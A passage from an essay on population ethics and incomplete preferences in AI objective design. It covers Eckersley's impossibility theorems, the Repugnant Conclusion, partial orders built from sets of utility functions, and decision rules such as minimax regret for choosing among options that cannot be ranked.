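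*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends this kind of result to infinite populations and to preferences that also violate Continuity. This matters for the view that autonomy or love has lexical priority over mild pleasure. That view violates Continuity because it implies that even the smallest chance of a higher good can be worth more than any amount of a lower one.

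Harsanyi's argument is therefore a good reason to add up people's utilities but not to insist on one set of weights. A designer who finds it convincing could still give a system a range of defensible weightings, as the hospital committee did.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The remaining argument is that a complete ranking will have some unwelcome consequence, but that we can accept it. The philosopher Michael Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in his 2008 article *In Defence of Repugnance*. His main argument uses principles close to those in the cycle of four populations.

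1. Q (ten people at welfare 101 and 1,990 at 1) is better than P (ten people at 100), because the original ten gain and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. S (2,000 people at 3) is better than Q, because total and average welfare are higher and there is no inequality.
3. By transitivity, S is better than P.

With larger numbers, the same steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer therefore rejects the Quality condition and keeps the rest. He also explains why the conclusion seems repugnant even if it is true. People cannot picture the difference between a million lives and a billion. They tend to ask which of the two lives they would prefer, which ignores the number of people living them. And they may imagine a life barely worth living as worse than it is.

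These explanations weaken the intuition, but some of them also apply to Huemer's premises. Someone who can't picture a billion lives may misjudge whether tiny gains for a billion people make up for large losses to a few. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not avoid Arrhenius's 2011 theorem either, and anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

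In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory of population ethics is inadequate. They did not claim that the conclusion is true, and they disagreed about which theory is best. The co-authors included Gustafsson and Toby Ord, whom Eckersley had thanked for help in framing his problem.

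Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson, who also signed the statement, gave a further reason in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021). Philosophers usually define the repugnant conclusion as a comparison between two whole populations. Spears and Budolfson included people whom the choice does not affect, and proved that every plausible ranking then implies some version of the conclusion.

Average welfare can lead to this conclusion even though it is supposed to avoid it. Suppose 1,000 people exist, all at welfare −100. Adding ten excellent lives at welfare 100 raises the average to about −98. Adding 1,000 drab lives at welfare 1 raises it to −49.5, so average welfare favours the drab lives. The same result holds for any number of excellent lives, provided there are enough existing sufferers and enough drab lives are added.

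If every plausible ranking has this fault, the fault cannot be a reason to prefer one of them to another. The argument less clearly supports having a complete ranking at all, since a critic could take it as one more sign that no complete ranking matches our judgements.

### Eckersley's replies

Eckersley knew that some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but he called it irresponsible to build any such choice into a deployed system while there is so little political agreement about it.

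The joint statement does not remove this objection. Twenty-nine scholars agreed that one test should not disqualify a theory, which is much less than agreeing on a theory that a government could put into software. A system may also apply a ranking to thousands of decisions before anyone notices a problem, whereas a philosopher who defends the ranking can change their mind.

The objection is weaker where the disputed cases rarely arise. A system that schedules operations for existing patients could add up their welfare without deciding how to compare populations of different sizes. A designer who refuses to choose a ranking still has to decide what the system does when it cannot rank its options, and that decision may be just as controversial.

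Eckersley also argued that a designer cannot avoid the choice by finding a better compromise between total and average welfare. The simplest compromise is a fixed (linear) exchange rate, but he thought that such a rate between a total and an average makes no conceptual sense. A rate that seems reasonable for today's population could become meaningless if technology allowed a much larger population.

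Suppose we score a world by adding its total welfare to eight billion times its average welfare. The two parts are equal in any world of eight billion people, but average welfare has almost no effect on the score when the population is much larger. If eight billion people each have welfare 100, each part is 800 billion and the score is 1.6 trillion. If eight trillion people each have welfare 1, the total is eight trillion and the average contributes only eight billion, or about 0.1% of the score. The larger world scores much higher despite its far lower average welfare.

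A formula that gives less weight to each extra unit of total welfare still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but at larger populations. For example, one such formula adds the square root of total welfare to 100,000 times average welfare. Ten billion people at welfare 100 then score 11 million, of which the average contributes ten million. But 120 trillion people at welfare 1 score slightly more. Eckersley makes the general point that any weighting of total welfare that rises without limit eventually has this result.

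We could instead cap how much total welfare can contribute to the score. That avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if average welfare counts for enough. But once the contribution from total welfare is close to the cap, extra people can add almost nothing to it, so the ranking depends almost entirely on average welfare. The formula can then favour adding one tortured person over adding many people whose lives are good but below the average, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

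Eckersley also considered a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote, and a function called softmin, which gives most weight to whichever objective is doing worst while still responding to the others. He argued that both have a version of the exchange-rate problem. A parliament requires a rule for how many votes each theory gets, and softmin requires a common scale for comparing how badly each objective is doing. Arrhenius's theorems apply to any complete ranking that results, however sophisticated the formula is.

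## What does a partial order escape, and at what cost?

A partial order avoids the cycle of four populations by leaving some pairs of them unranked. How much of a drawback this is depends on which pairs are unranked and whether they stay unranked as the populations grow. Both are easier to see if we build the order from several complete rankings.

### Several utility functions instead of one

A single utility function cannot represent a partial order, because it ranks every pair of options. A set of functions can represent one under a unanimity rule, where A is at least as good as B only if every function gives A at least as high a number as B. If one function gives A the higher number and another gives B the higher number, A and B are incomparable.

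The hospital committee's range of defensible weightings is one such set. The table shows two of the committee's plans and a new one, Phased, under the two weightings at the ends of the range.

| Plan | Function 1 (50/20/30) | Function 2 (60/20/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 57 | 62 |
| Regional | 58 | 56 |
| Phased | 57.2 | 57 |

No plan scores higher than another on both functions, so all three are incomparable. Considering the weightings between the two ends doesn't change this. A plan's total at any of those weightings lies proportionally between its two totals in the table, so a plan that scores higher than another at both ends also scores higher at every weighting in between.

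The functions also rank gambles by expected utility. A fair coin toss between Central and Regional has expected utilities of 57.5 and 59 under the two functions, so the toss is better than the Phased plan, even though neither Central nor Regional is better than Phased.

Aumann's 1962 theory used a single function that matches the agent's preferences wherever the agent has any. That function also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves open, so nobody can recover the gaps from it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of functions can do better. If an agent's preferences over lotteries meet the standard axioms apart from completeness, some set of utility functions represents them exactly, gaps included, and the set is unique in a well-defined sense. (The proof assumes that the possible outcomes form a compact metric space,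 a technical condition that any finite list of outcomes meets.)

The theorem does not explain why an agent should have several functions. The hospital example used the model of incomparability from *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021), which takes the set to contain every permissible ranking. On this reading, a gap in the ordering reflects freedom in how to weigh the considerations.

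### Why one gap is never enough

Suppose a requirement makes A at least as good as B. A ranking that puts B above A contradicts the requirement. A partial order that leaves A and B incomparable neither contradicts it nor fully meets it, which Eckersley called "uncertain satisfaction". He thought human supervisors were sometimes torn between options in this way. He noted that existing systems treat a supervisor's hesitation either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good.

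Eckersley then asked how many of the compared pairs in a cycle a partial order has to leave incomparable. In a cyclic theorem, the requirements make each outcome in a list w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, …, w<sub>n</sub> at least as good as the one before, and also make w<sub>1</sub> at least as good as w<sub>n</sub>. At least one of these steps has to be a strict improvement, since otherwise the outcomes could all be equally good. His first theorem is that at least two of the compared pairs must be incomparable.

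1. Suppose only one does. We can number the outcomes so that it is the comparison between w<sub>n</sub> and w<sub>1</sub>.
2. All the other requirements hold in full, so w<sub>2</sub> is at least as good as w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>3</sub> is at least as good as w<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to w<sub>n</sub>.
3. By transitivity, w<sub>n</sub> is at least as good as w<sub>1</sub>.
4. So w<sub>n</sub> and w<sub>1</sub> are comparable after all, which contradicts step 1.

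Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested the strategy of this proof. According to Hájek and Rabinowicz, the philosopher Toby Handfield had already shown in 2014 that arguments of this kind remain inconsistent with one gap, but that two gaps can be enough to remove the inconsistency. Two gaps cut the circle into two chains, neither of which contains a contradiction. This is less drastic than an idea Arrhenius considered in 2004, that moral theory does not apply to such cycles at all.

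### Three ways to break the cycle

The four populations were P (ten people at welfare 100), Q (ten at 101 and 1,990 at 1), R (2,000 at 2) and S (2,000 at 3). Dominance Addition implies that Q is not worse than P. Inequality Aversion makes R at least as good as Q, Egalitarian Dominance makes S better than R, and Quality makes P at least as good as S.

If we keep Quality and Egalitarian Dominance in full, then P is at least as good as S and S is better than R, so P is better than R.

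- Q must be incomparable with P. If Q were at least as good as P, it would be better than R, which contradicts Inequality Aversion. If it were worse than P, that would contradict Dominance Addition.
- Q must be incomparable with R. If R were at least as good as Q, P would be better than Q, which contradicts Dominance Addition. If R were worse than Q, that would contradict Inequality Aversion.

Q is then incomparable with S too. If S were at least as good as Q, P would also be at least as good as Q, and if Q were at least as good as S, Q would be better than R. The gaps we chose rule out both results, so they force this gap even though none of the four requirements compares Q with S in this cycle.

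Complete rankings that the earlier sections rejected can produce this partial order. Average welfare ranks the populations P, S, R, Q from best to worst and violates Dominance Addition. The lexical ranking, which counts higher goods such as autonomy before lower ones, ranks them Q, P, S, R and violates Inequality Aversion. If we put both rankings in a set and apply the unanimity rule, P is better than S, S is better than R, and Q is incomparable with all three. Each ranking contradicts one requirement, but the other meets it, so together they contradict none. Pairing total welfare (S, R, Q, P) with each of these rankings gives two more combinations.

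| Rankings in the set | What remains ranked | Gaps in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Average and lexical | P above S above R | P and Q; Q and R |
| Total and average | S above R above Q | P and Q; P and S |
| Total and lexical | Q above P; S above R | Q and R; P and S |

Each combination leaves exactly two of the cycle's four comparisons open, which is the minimum that Eckersley's theorem allows.

### How many conditions does this weaken?

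An ordering with two gaps may weaken only one condition. Eckersley's Dominance Addition requires only that the addition "doesn't make a population worse". If P and Q are incomparable, Q is not worse than P, so the condition holds in full. The first combination in the table therefore weakens only Inequality Aversion, and the second weakens only Quality.

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, states a stronger condition, which requires the addition to make the population better. Leaving P and Q unranked violates that version, so the count goes back up to two. In a complete ranking, the two wordings differ only over ties, but in a partial order they also differ when two populations are unranked. The weaker wording seems to keep most of the condition's appeal, which came mainly from the thought that extra lives worth living do no harm. But someone who is moved by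 the gain to all ten original people will want the stronger one.

On the weaker wording, the set containing total and average welfare meets Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance for populations of every size, and it needs no exchange rate between the two. But it cannot rule out the crowded world. However many excellent lives P contains, a large enough population of drab lives has more total welfare, so P is not better than it. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel, 2015) calls this result, that some larger number of mediocre lives would not be worse, the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. A system with this objective would have no reason either to bring about the crowded world or to avoid it.

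### Gaps that persist at every size

A designer who wants to rule out the crowded world has to keep Quality and open the gap between Q and R. This is a bigger sacrifice than it looks, because Inequality Aversion requires only that equality be at least as good for some large enough number of worse-off people, not for 1,990 in particular.

Suppose a system finds Q and R incomparable when 1,990 people gain, but ranks R above Q when two million gain. It then satisfies Inequality Aversion, and we can rebuild the cycle with two million people in Q, R and S. To escape every such cycle, the system has to find Q and R incomparable for two million people and for every larger number. Eckersley's theorem requires two gaps per cycle, but there is a cycle for every population size.

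Arrhenius uses John Broome's term "greedy" for incomparability that spreads this far beyond its intuitive limits. Even if one person's slight loss is incomparable with another person's similar gain, it is hard to believe that no number of such gains would outweigh the loss.

The gap between Central and Regional was not greedy. Three extra points on length of life closed it, because on every defensible weighting a finite gain in length of life could make up for less fairness. A gap can remain after every increase only if no increase is enough on at least one ranking in the set. Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate this with four populations of music listeners. Some people spend their lives listening to Bach, a larger number to Strauss, a still larger number to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge number to the local army band. Everyone agrees that the quality falls at each step. They also agree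 that no number of listeners can make up for a drop from music to muzak, and that enough listeners can make up for any smaller drop, but they disagree about where muzak begins.

| Where muzak begins | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Kenny G | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Strauss | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Two of the three rankings favour each move to a larger audience, yet all three put Bach above the army band. (Without the army band, this is Condorcet's cycle.) Hájek and Rabinowicz say that one option is "almost better" than another when nearly all the permissible rankings favour it. Two in three is a weak case of "nearly all", but the share can be much higher in a longer series. With 101 populations, 99 out of 100 rankings could favour each step while all of them put the first population above the last.

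Paradoxes of this kind are so persuasive because people easily mistake "almost better" for "better", even though only "better" is transitive.

The explanation has a drawback. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that if the rankings in the set are complete and transitive, each must have a threshold at which a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. So the partial order contains many sharp jumps like the lexical view's, in different places. This helps a designer, who no longer has to defend one location for the jump, but anyone who thinks that no slight loss could matter so much will reject every ranking in the set. The set could instead contain rankings that have gaps of their own and no thresholds, but those gaps would then need an explanation.

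### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

Parfit hoped that gaps in the ordering would let him reject the Repugnant Conclusion. In his example, neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and by the small-improvement test they were not tied either. Parfit called such things "imprecisely equal" and insisted that the imprecision was not due to ignorance.

In a 2014 lecture, Parfit traced the imprecision to population size, suggesting that worlds with different numbers of people are less precisely comparable. Arrhenius wrote a criticism of this for the journal issue that would include the lecture. At the last minute, Parfit changed his text and traced the imprecision to conflicts between values instead, so the criticism appeared alongside an article that no longer made the claim.

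The cycle shows why he needed the change. Q and R are the same size, so imprecision that comes from differences in population size cannot leave them unranked. It could do that only to P and Q and to P and S, and leaving P and S unranked gives up Quality. A conflict of values can leave Q and R unranked, because R has more welfare, more equally shared, but Q's ten best-off people may have art, science and deep friendships that nobody in R has.

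Parfit went further and wrote that a slight loss of quality could never outweigh a gain in numbers or be outweighed by one. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this goes too far, because it implies that a world would not be better if everyone's excellent life lost one second of pleasure and millions more people had such lives. Gaps in the ordering at a few steps are enough to block the argument.

Arrhenius doubts that the conflict of values arises where Parfit needs it. The move from Q to R takes a great deal from ten people, but the argument can reach a drab world in small stages, each an addition followed by an equalization. In one of Parfit's examples, equalization lowers the best-off from 101 to 99 and raises everyone else from 95 to 99. The best things in life get slightly worse for some people and improve by more for others. Parfit admitted that a gap here was implausible in itself, but he found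 the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

Arrhenius also describes a version in which the best things in life never disappear. Someone might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, so that their life as a whole is barely worth living. Parfit called a world of such people "Roller-Coaster Z", as opposed to "Drab Z", where people have little beyond muzak and potatoes. If the lives in the series differ only in how much suffering they contain, equalizing welfare spreads the suffering more evenly without any loss of art or friendship, so equality doesn't conflict with preserving the best things in life.

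Parfit saw that Roller-Coaster Z raised questions but set them aside. He could have accepted that Roller-Coaster Z is better than a world of excellent lives, and used imprecision only to deny that Drab Z is better. Arrhenius, who credits the point to Tim Campbell, shows that this response fails. If a Drab Z is the same size as Roller-Coaster Z and everyone in it is slightly better off than anyone in Roller-Coaster Z, then it is better than Roller-Coaster Z by Egalitarian Dominance. By transitivity, it is also better than the world of excellent lives.

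A defender could treat suffering as a separate value, as Eckersley's list of objectives suggests. That would give a reason to think that adding the suffering people was bad, which means rejecting Dominance Addition outright. It would not make the populations before and after the equalizing step incomparable, because suffering does not increase at that step.

Arrhenius's remaining reply uses Non-Elitism, the condition that one person's slight loss is worth accepting if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. Each of them gains about as much as the one person loses, or more, so Parfit cannot attribute the gap to a trade of a few great losses for many small gains. Yet repeated uses of Non-Elitism lead from Q to R, and to stop them Parfit needs a greedy gap between one small loss and any number of gains at least as large.

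This last reply assumes finite fine-grainedness, the small steps that the lexical view denies. Parfit could deny them too, but his gaps would then depend on the same disputed claim about welfare as the lexical ranking, and the same argument from pain would apply to them.

### A neutral range for new lives

Another proposal puts the gaps in the value of adding a person. Many people think that a new person with a modestly good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson turned this into a theory with a range of "critical levels". For each critical level c in the range, we subtract c from everyone's welfare and add up the results:

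V<sub>c</sub>(A) = (a<sub>1</sub> − c) + (a<sub>2</sub> − c) + … + (a<sub>n</sub> − c),

where a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> are the welfare levels of the people in A. One population is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every c in the range. This is again a set of functions with a unanimity rule. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5.

| Population | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 5 |
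|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 950 |
| Q | 3,000 | −7,000 |
| R | 4,000 | −6,000 |
| S | 6,000 | −4,000 |

S is better than R and R is better than Q, while P is incomparable with all three. The same pairs are incomparable with total and average welfare, so this theory also implies the Weak Repugnant Conclusion.

We could make P better than S by starting the range at 4. But then 1,000 new people at welfare 1 would lower the total by at least 3,000, while one new person at −1 would lower it by at most 6. Adding the one person whose life is worse than nothing would be better than adding the 1,000, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. If the range starts at 0, the theory avoids that but still implies a weaker version, in which adding one person at −100 is incomparable with adding 1,000 people at 1.

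Broome rejected this theory in his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*. P and Q don't involve different values, as patriotism and love did for Sartre's torn student. If lives worth living are valuable, Q simply has more of that value. Nebel agrees, and compares a world with one person at −1 to a world with that person and a second person at −1. The second world is plainly worse. But if a difference in the number of people created a margin of imprecision, a life only slightly worse than nothing should fall inside the margin, and the two worlds should be incomparable. Someone could answer that even slight badness overcomes the margin, but they would need to explain why slight goodness does not.

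The range is also greedy, meaning that a supposedly neutral addition can offset a definite harm. If the ten people in P each lose one point, the result is clearly worse. Now add three people at welfare 5, which the theory does not count as an improvement when c is 5. The combined change is a gain of 5 at c = 0 and a loss of 10 at c = 5, so the new population is incomparable with P, even though everyone in P is worse off.

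Broome's own theory uses the same formula but interprets the range differently. He thinks that there is one critical level, but that it is vague which level that is. P is then better than S, worse than S, or equally good, though we cannot say which. Eckersley cites it as a theory that appears to satisfy his bounds, and with this range it does leave exactly two of the cycle's comparisons unsettled. Strictly, though, it is a complete ranking with a vague boundary, not a partial order.

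Broome also argued that a relation cannot have both gaps and vague boundaries. He relied on the principle that if we can deny that B is better than A, but cannot deny that A is better than B, then A is better. This would be a problem for any partial order, since hardly anyone could say exactly where its gaps end. Nebel offers a counterexample about flatness. If a table is flat, we can deny that the pavement is flatter. But if it is vague whether the pavement is flat too, we can neither deny nor assert that the table is flatter.

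### Gaps that come from kinds of welfare

Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, still measures a population by its total welfare, but locates the gaps in the ordering within welfare itself. He divides welfare into an important dimension, which might include friendship, knowledge and virtue, and a trivial one, such as mild pleasure. He adds up each dimension separately, as in the lexical ranking.

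The lexical ranking places a single excellent life above any number of drab ones. Nebel finds this too extreme and would prefer that only some larger number of excellent lives, such as ten billion, rank above any number of drab ones. No complete ranking allows this if the value a life adds does not depend on who else exists.

1. Suppose one excellent life is not better than a million drab lives. By completeness, the million drab lives are at least as good.
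2. Start with ten billion excellent lives and replace them one at a time, each with a million drab lives. Every replacement leaves things at least as good as before.
3. At the end, a population of drab lives is at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which is what we wanted to rule out.

Gaps in the ordering block step 1. One excellent life can be incomparable with a million drab lives, and a series of swaps between incomparable outcomes can end in an outcome that is comparable with the first.

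Nebel's rule sets a threshold for each dimension, Δ for the important one and δ for the trivial one. One population is better than another if its lead on the important dimension is greater than Δ, regardless of how they compare on the trivial one. With a smaller lead, it is still better if it is no worse on the trivial dimension, or if its lead on the important dimension divided by its loss on the trivial one is greater than Δ/δ. If neither population is better, they are incomparable, unless they are the same on both dimensions.

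Suppose an excellent life has 5 units of important welfare, a drab life has 1 unit of trivial welfare, Δ is 100, and δ is 1,000.

| Excellent lives | Better than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 49 drab lives | 50 or more |
| 20 | up to 999 drab lives | 1,000 or more |
| 21 | any number of drab lives | none |

These gaps serve a different purpose from Eckersley's. If P has at least 21 excellent lives, Nebel's rule fully satisfies Quality, Dominance Addition and Egalitarian Dominance. It therefore ranks Q above R, which violates Inequality Aversion rather than leaving it uncertain. The gaps only make the violation less extreme, because a few excellent lives need not outweigh everything else.

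They are also greedy, since no number of drab lives is better than one excellent life. Here, at least, a conflict of values can explain the greediness. Nebel imagines a choice between sparing a tortured prisoner a few hours of agony and curing many other people's mild headaches. He thinks either choice is permissible if there are enough headaches, but that it would be wrong to cure them instead of sparing the prisoner a year of agony.

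Nebel's order violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of Independence when options involve risk. He applies his rule to the expected amount of each kind of welfare, and a certainty of 21 excellent lives is better than a certainty of a million drab ones. But if both options depend on a coin toss, with nothing if it lands tails, the expected important welfare falls from 105 to 52.5, which is below the threshold, and the two gambles are incomparable. Because of this violation, no set of utility functions of the kind Dubra and colleagues describe can represent Nebel's order.

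The same feature means that a donor may have no duty to support either of two long-shot charities alone, yet have a duty to support both. Nebel accepts this. He suggests that if someone has promised two cookies to a friend's two children and eats one, eating the other might not be an additional wrong.

Nebel has since come to doubt that incommensurable values are possible. In a 2021 paper with Cian Dorr and Jake Zuehl, he argued that when a comparative word in a natural language applies to two things, either one ranks above the other or they rank equally. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer with an imaginary society in which people's standing depends only on descent. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins are then not equal, yet neither stands higher than the other, and nothing about the case is vague. Hájek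 and Rabinowicz add that even if the ordinary word "better" ranks every pair of things it applies to, a technical term that leaves some pairs unranked may still be worth having.

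## How should an agent choose between options it cannot rank?

Eckersley wrote that the largest difficulty with partial orders is knowing how an agent should act when it cannot rank its options. He listed several strategies, such as doing nothing or asking a supervisor, and thought none was ideal but some would work in some settings. Decision theorists have added rules that choose more selectively.

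Central, Regional and Phased make a good test, because none of these hospital plans beats another on both of the committee's extreme weightings. (The last column belongs to a rule explained below.)

| Plan | Total at 50/20/30 | Total at 60/20/20 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 57 | 62 | 1 |
| Regional | 58 | 56 | 6 |
| Phased | 57.2 | 57 | 5 |

### Rules for narrowing the choice

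Maximality permits any option that no available option beats. Here it permits all three plans, so it does not help the committee choose. It even permits Phased, which is not the best plan under any weighting the committee accepts.

A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one permissible utility function, which leaves Central and Regional. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* describes a similar case with three desserts. Apple pie is delicious but unhealthy, and blueberries are healthy but dull. A cantaloupe cake is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly tastier than the blueberries. Neither the pie nor the blueberries beats the cake, but there may be no permissible way of weighing health against taste that ranks the cake first.

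The stricter rule can also exclude excellent compromises. Suppose the only permissible functions are those of two doctors. Treatment X scores 100 on one and 0 on the other, Y scores 0 and 100, and Z scores 99 on both. Z is not best on either function, so the rule forbids it. If we add the average of the two functions to the set, the rule permits Z, even though the addition does not change which treatments beat which. The rule therefore needs more information than a partial order contains.

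Minimax regret handles compromises better. A plan's regret under a given weighting is the gap between its total and the best plan's total, and the rule picks the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. Here it picks Central, because Central is never more than one point behind the best plan, while Regional can be six points behind.

This choice depends on the units of each function. If we multiply every total at 50/20/30 by ten, that function still represents the same preferences, but Central's greatest regret rises to 10, and we would choose Regional, whose greatest regret is 6. The hospital totals share a scale, but the functions of rival moral theories may not.

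The rule's choice can also change when someone adds an option that it does not pick. If only Regional and Phased are available, their greatest regrets are 1 and 0.8, so the rule picks Phased. Adding a Rural plan with totals of 59 and 55 raises Phased's greatest regret to 1.8. Regional's stays at 1 and Rural's is 2, so the rule now picks Regional.

### Picking, waiting, asking and searching

An agent could pick at random among the options that nothing beats. A single coin toss between Central and Regional seems harmless, but a series of tosses may not be. Suppose the authority has Central+ and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap it for Regional. If it swaps, it tosses again to decide whether to swap Regional for Central. It has a 25% chance of ending up with Central, which is worse than the plan it started with. (Thornley's rule against money pumps would prevent this.)

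Another strategy on Eckersley's list is to treat unranked options as equally good. This permits the same coin toss, but it also means that the smallest improvement to one option decides the choice, even when the committee still cannot rank the two.

An agent that keeps to a default switches only to an option that beats its current one. An authority that already has Phased would refuse Central because Central scores 0.2 points lower on one weighting, even though it scores five points higher on the other. An authority with the same views that already had Central would keep it. The rule also assumes that waiting is acceptable, which it is not when a donated liver is deteriorating.

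Asking a person works when hard choices are rare or not urgent. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and cannot rank the leading options in 5% of them. If a supervisor spends three minutes on each of those 500 cases, the work takes 25 hours a day. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. The supervisor may also find the options incomparable. Asking then gives the decision to someone who can be held responsible for it, but that person still needs a way to choose.

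Searching for a better option can remove the problem. Three more points on length of life would make Central better than every plan in the table, so the authority could spend a month looking for a cheap way to gain them, such as faster ambulances. This fails in an emergency, and also whenever the gap is greedy, since then no improvement of the relevant kind is large enough. Eckersley adds that a very capable agent could do research to break the tie. That would help if there were a right answer the agent didn't know, but not if there were no right answer.

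### Two boxes and a dollar

Risk creates a further problem because an agent can compare gambles as wholes or compare their outcomes in each possible case. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discussed people who have no preference between two items, even after a slight improvement, or "sweetening", to one of them. In his "opaque sweetening" puzzle, the items are hidden in boxes.

1. You cannot rank a ski holiday against a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either does not change this.
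2. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in which box.
3. They add a dollar to the left box. You know this, but you cannot see inside the boxes.
4. You may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday and $1 |
| Right box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

The argument for taking the left box is that it has the higher expected utility under every permissible utility function. Suppose one function gives skiing 10, the beach 7 and the dollar 0.1. The left box then has an expected utility of 8.6 and the right box 8.5. Swapping the values of skiing and the beach gives the same result. Whatever the values, both boxes offer the same chances of the same holidays, and the left one also contains a dollar. Hare cautiously sided with this view, which he called prospectism.

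The argument that you may take either box is based on your preferences under each result of the toss. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach. If it landed tails, you are choosing between the beach with a dollar and skiing. You have no preference in either case. You therefore know that you would have no preference if you could see inside the boxes, so it seems strange that not seeing inside should require you to take the left one.

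One defence of this second argument starts from the familiar principle that you may choose an option that is at least as good as every other in every case. By analogy, perhaps you may also choose an option that is never worse than any other. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* rejects the analogy because incomparable options may differ in ways that matter to the choice, while options that are equally good in every case do not.

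The same paper nevertheless argues that prospectism sometimes requires an option that is never better than the alternative and might be worse. Suppose there is a third result, as likely as each of the others, in which the left box is empty and the right box contains one cent. The left box is never better than the right, and in the third case it is worse. Prospectism still requires choosing the left box, provided a dollar is always worth more than a cent, because two chances of an extra dollar outweigh one chance of a cent.

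The rules for choosing among unranked options divide over the original puzzle according to how we apply them.

- Maximality requires the left box if we compare expected utilities, but permits either if we compare the prizes for heads and for tails separately.
- The rule that an option must be best on some function also requires the left box, unless the agent may use one function for heads and another for tails. (Hare considered a theory that allows this, but rejected it.)
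- Minimax regret picks the left box on either approach, because the dollar makes the largest possible disappointment slightly smaller.
- Random picking, keeping to a default and asking a person apply only if the agent counts the boxes as unranked. An agent that does so, and has the right box as its default, gives up a free dollar.

### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents a related puzzle that the argument for the left box does not solve. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, the same is true of matchsticks, and she is risk-neutral. She cannot rank keeping what she has against a trade in which she gains four of either item and loses two of the other.

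Someone now offers her a coin toss between two such trades. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she loses two matchsticks and gains four marbles. On average she gains one of each, which seems a good reason to play. But she prefers neither result to what she has, so it is hard to see why she should prefer the toss.

This doubt rests on Negative Dominance, the principle that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The partial order for the hospital plans violates this principle because it ranks a coin toss between Central and Regional above Phased without ranking either plan above Phased.

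But the toss is hard to reject, because Lederman derives a preference for it from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of Independence and the assumption that Mira values a gamble by its average when only one kind of item is at stake. The pair (4, −2) means a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good for Mira as what she has. So is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
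2. By Independence, an equal chance of all four results is also as good as what she has.
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The gamble is now better than what she has.
4. Two of its results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2).
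5. By Independence, the improved gamble is therefore as good as the coin toss between the two trades, so Mira should prefer that toss to what she has.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a general version of the conflict, in which Negative Dominance is incompatible with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. An agent that compares expected utilities across a set of utility functions keeps Independence and gives up Negative Dominance. Lederman also offers a theory that does the reverse, but he has doubts about both approaches. The remaining possibility, which he calls the "nuclear option", is to deny that incomplete preferences are rational.

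His examples also count against the view that Hare's chooser may take either box. Suppose Mira can choose a gamble on matchsticks (lose four on heads, gain four on tails) or one on marbles (lose two on heads, gain four on tails). The first is worth nothing on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But she plausibly has no preference between losing four matchsticks and losing two marbles, or between gaining four matchsticks and gaining four marbles. The principle that permits taking either box would therefore also permit her to choose the matchstick gamble.

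The case for playing Mira's coin toss is stronger for a machine that makes many similar decisions than it is for Mira. After 100 independent tosses, the machine would have about a 99.9% chance of having gained both marbles and matchsticks. A system that refused each toss because neither result was better would miss an almost certain improvement. This argument does not help with a decision that the system will face only once.

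Partial orders thus avoid the cycles in population ethics but lead to new conflicts when the options involve risk. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents another such impossibility result, showing that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a small set of plausible constraints.

### Can a machine tell that a choice is hard?

To use any of these rules, a system must first recognise that it cannot rank its options. Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers cannot do so, and calls this the Identification Problem.

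A weighted sum assumes completeness, so it can only produce a winner or a tie. At weights of about 51.4/20/28.6, Central and Regional have the same total. A system with those weights would treat them as equal and choose Central if it gained one extra point, but the committee would still be undecided.

A Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal options, has a different fault. It can contain equal options, incomparable options, and options that anyone could rank. The usual next step is to apply a weighted sum or leave the choice to someone else, and neither separates these cases.

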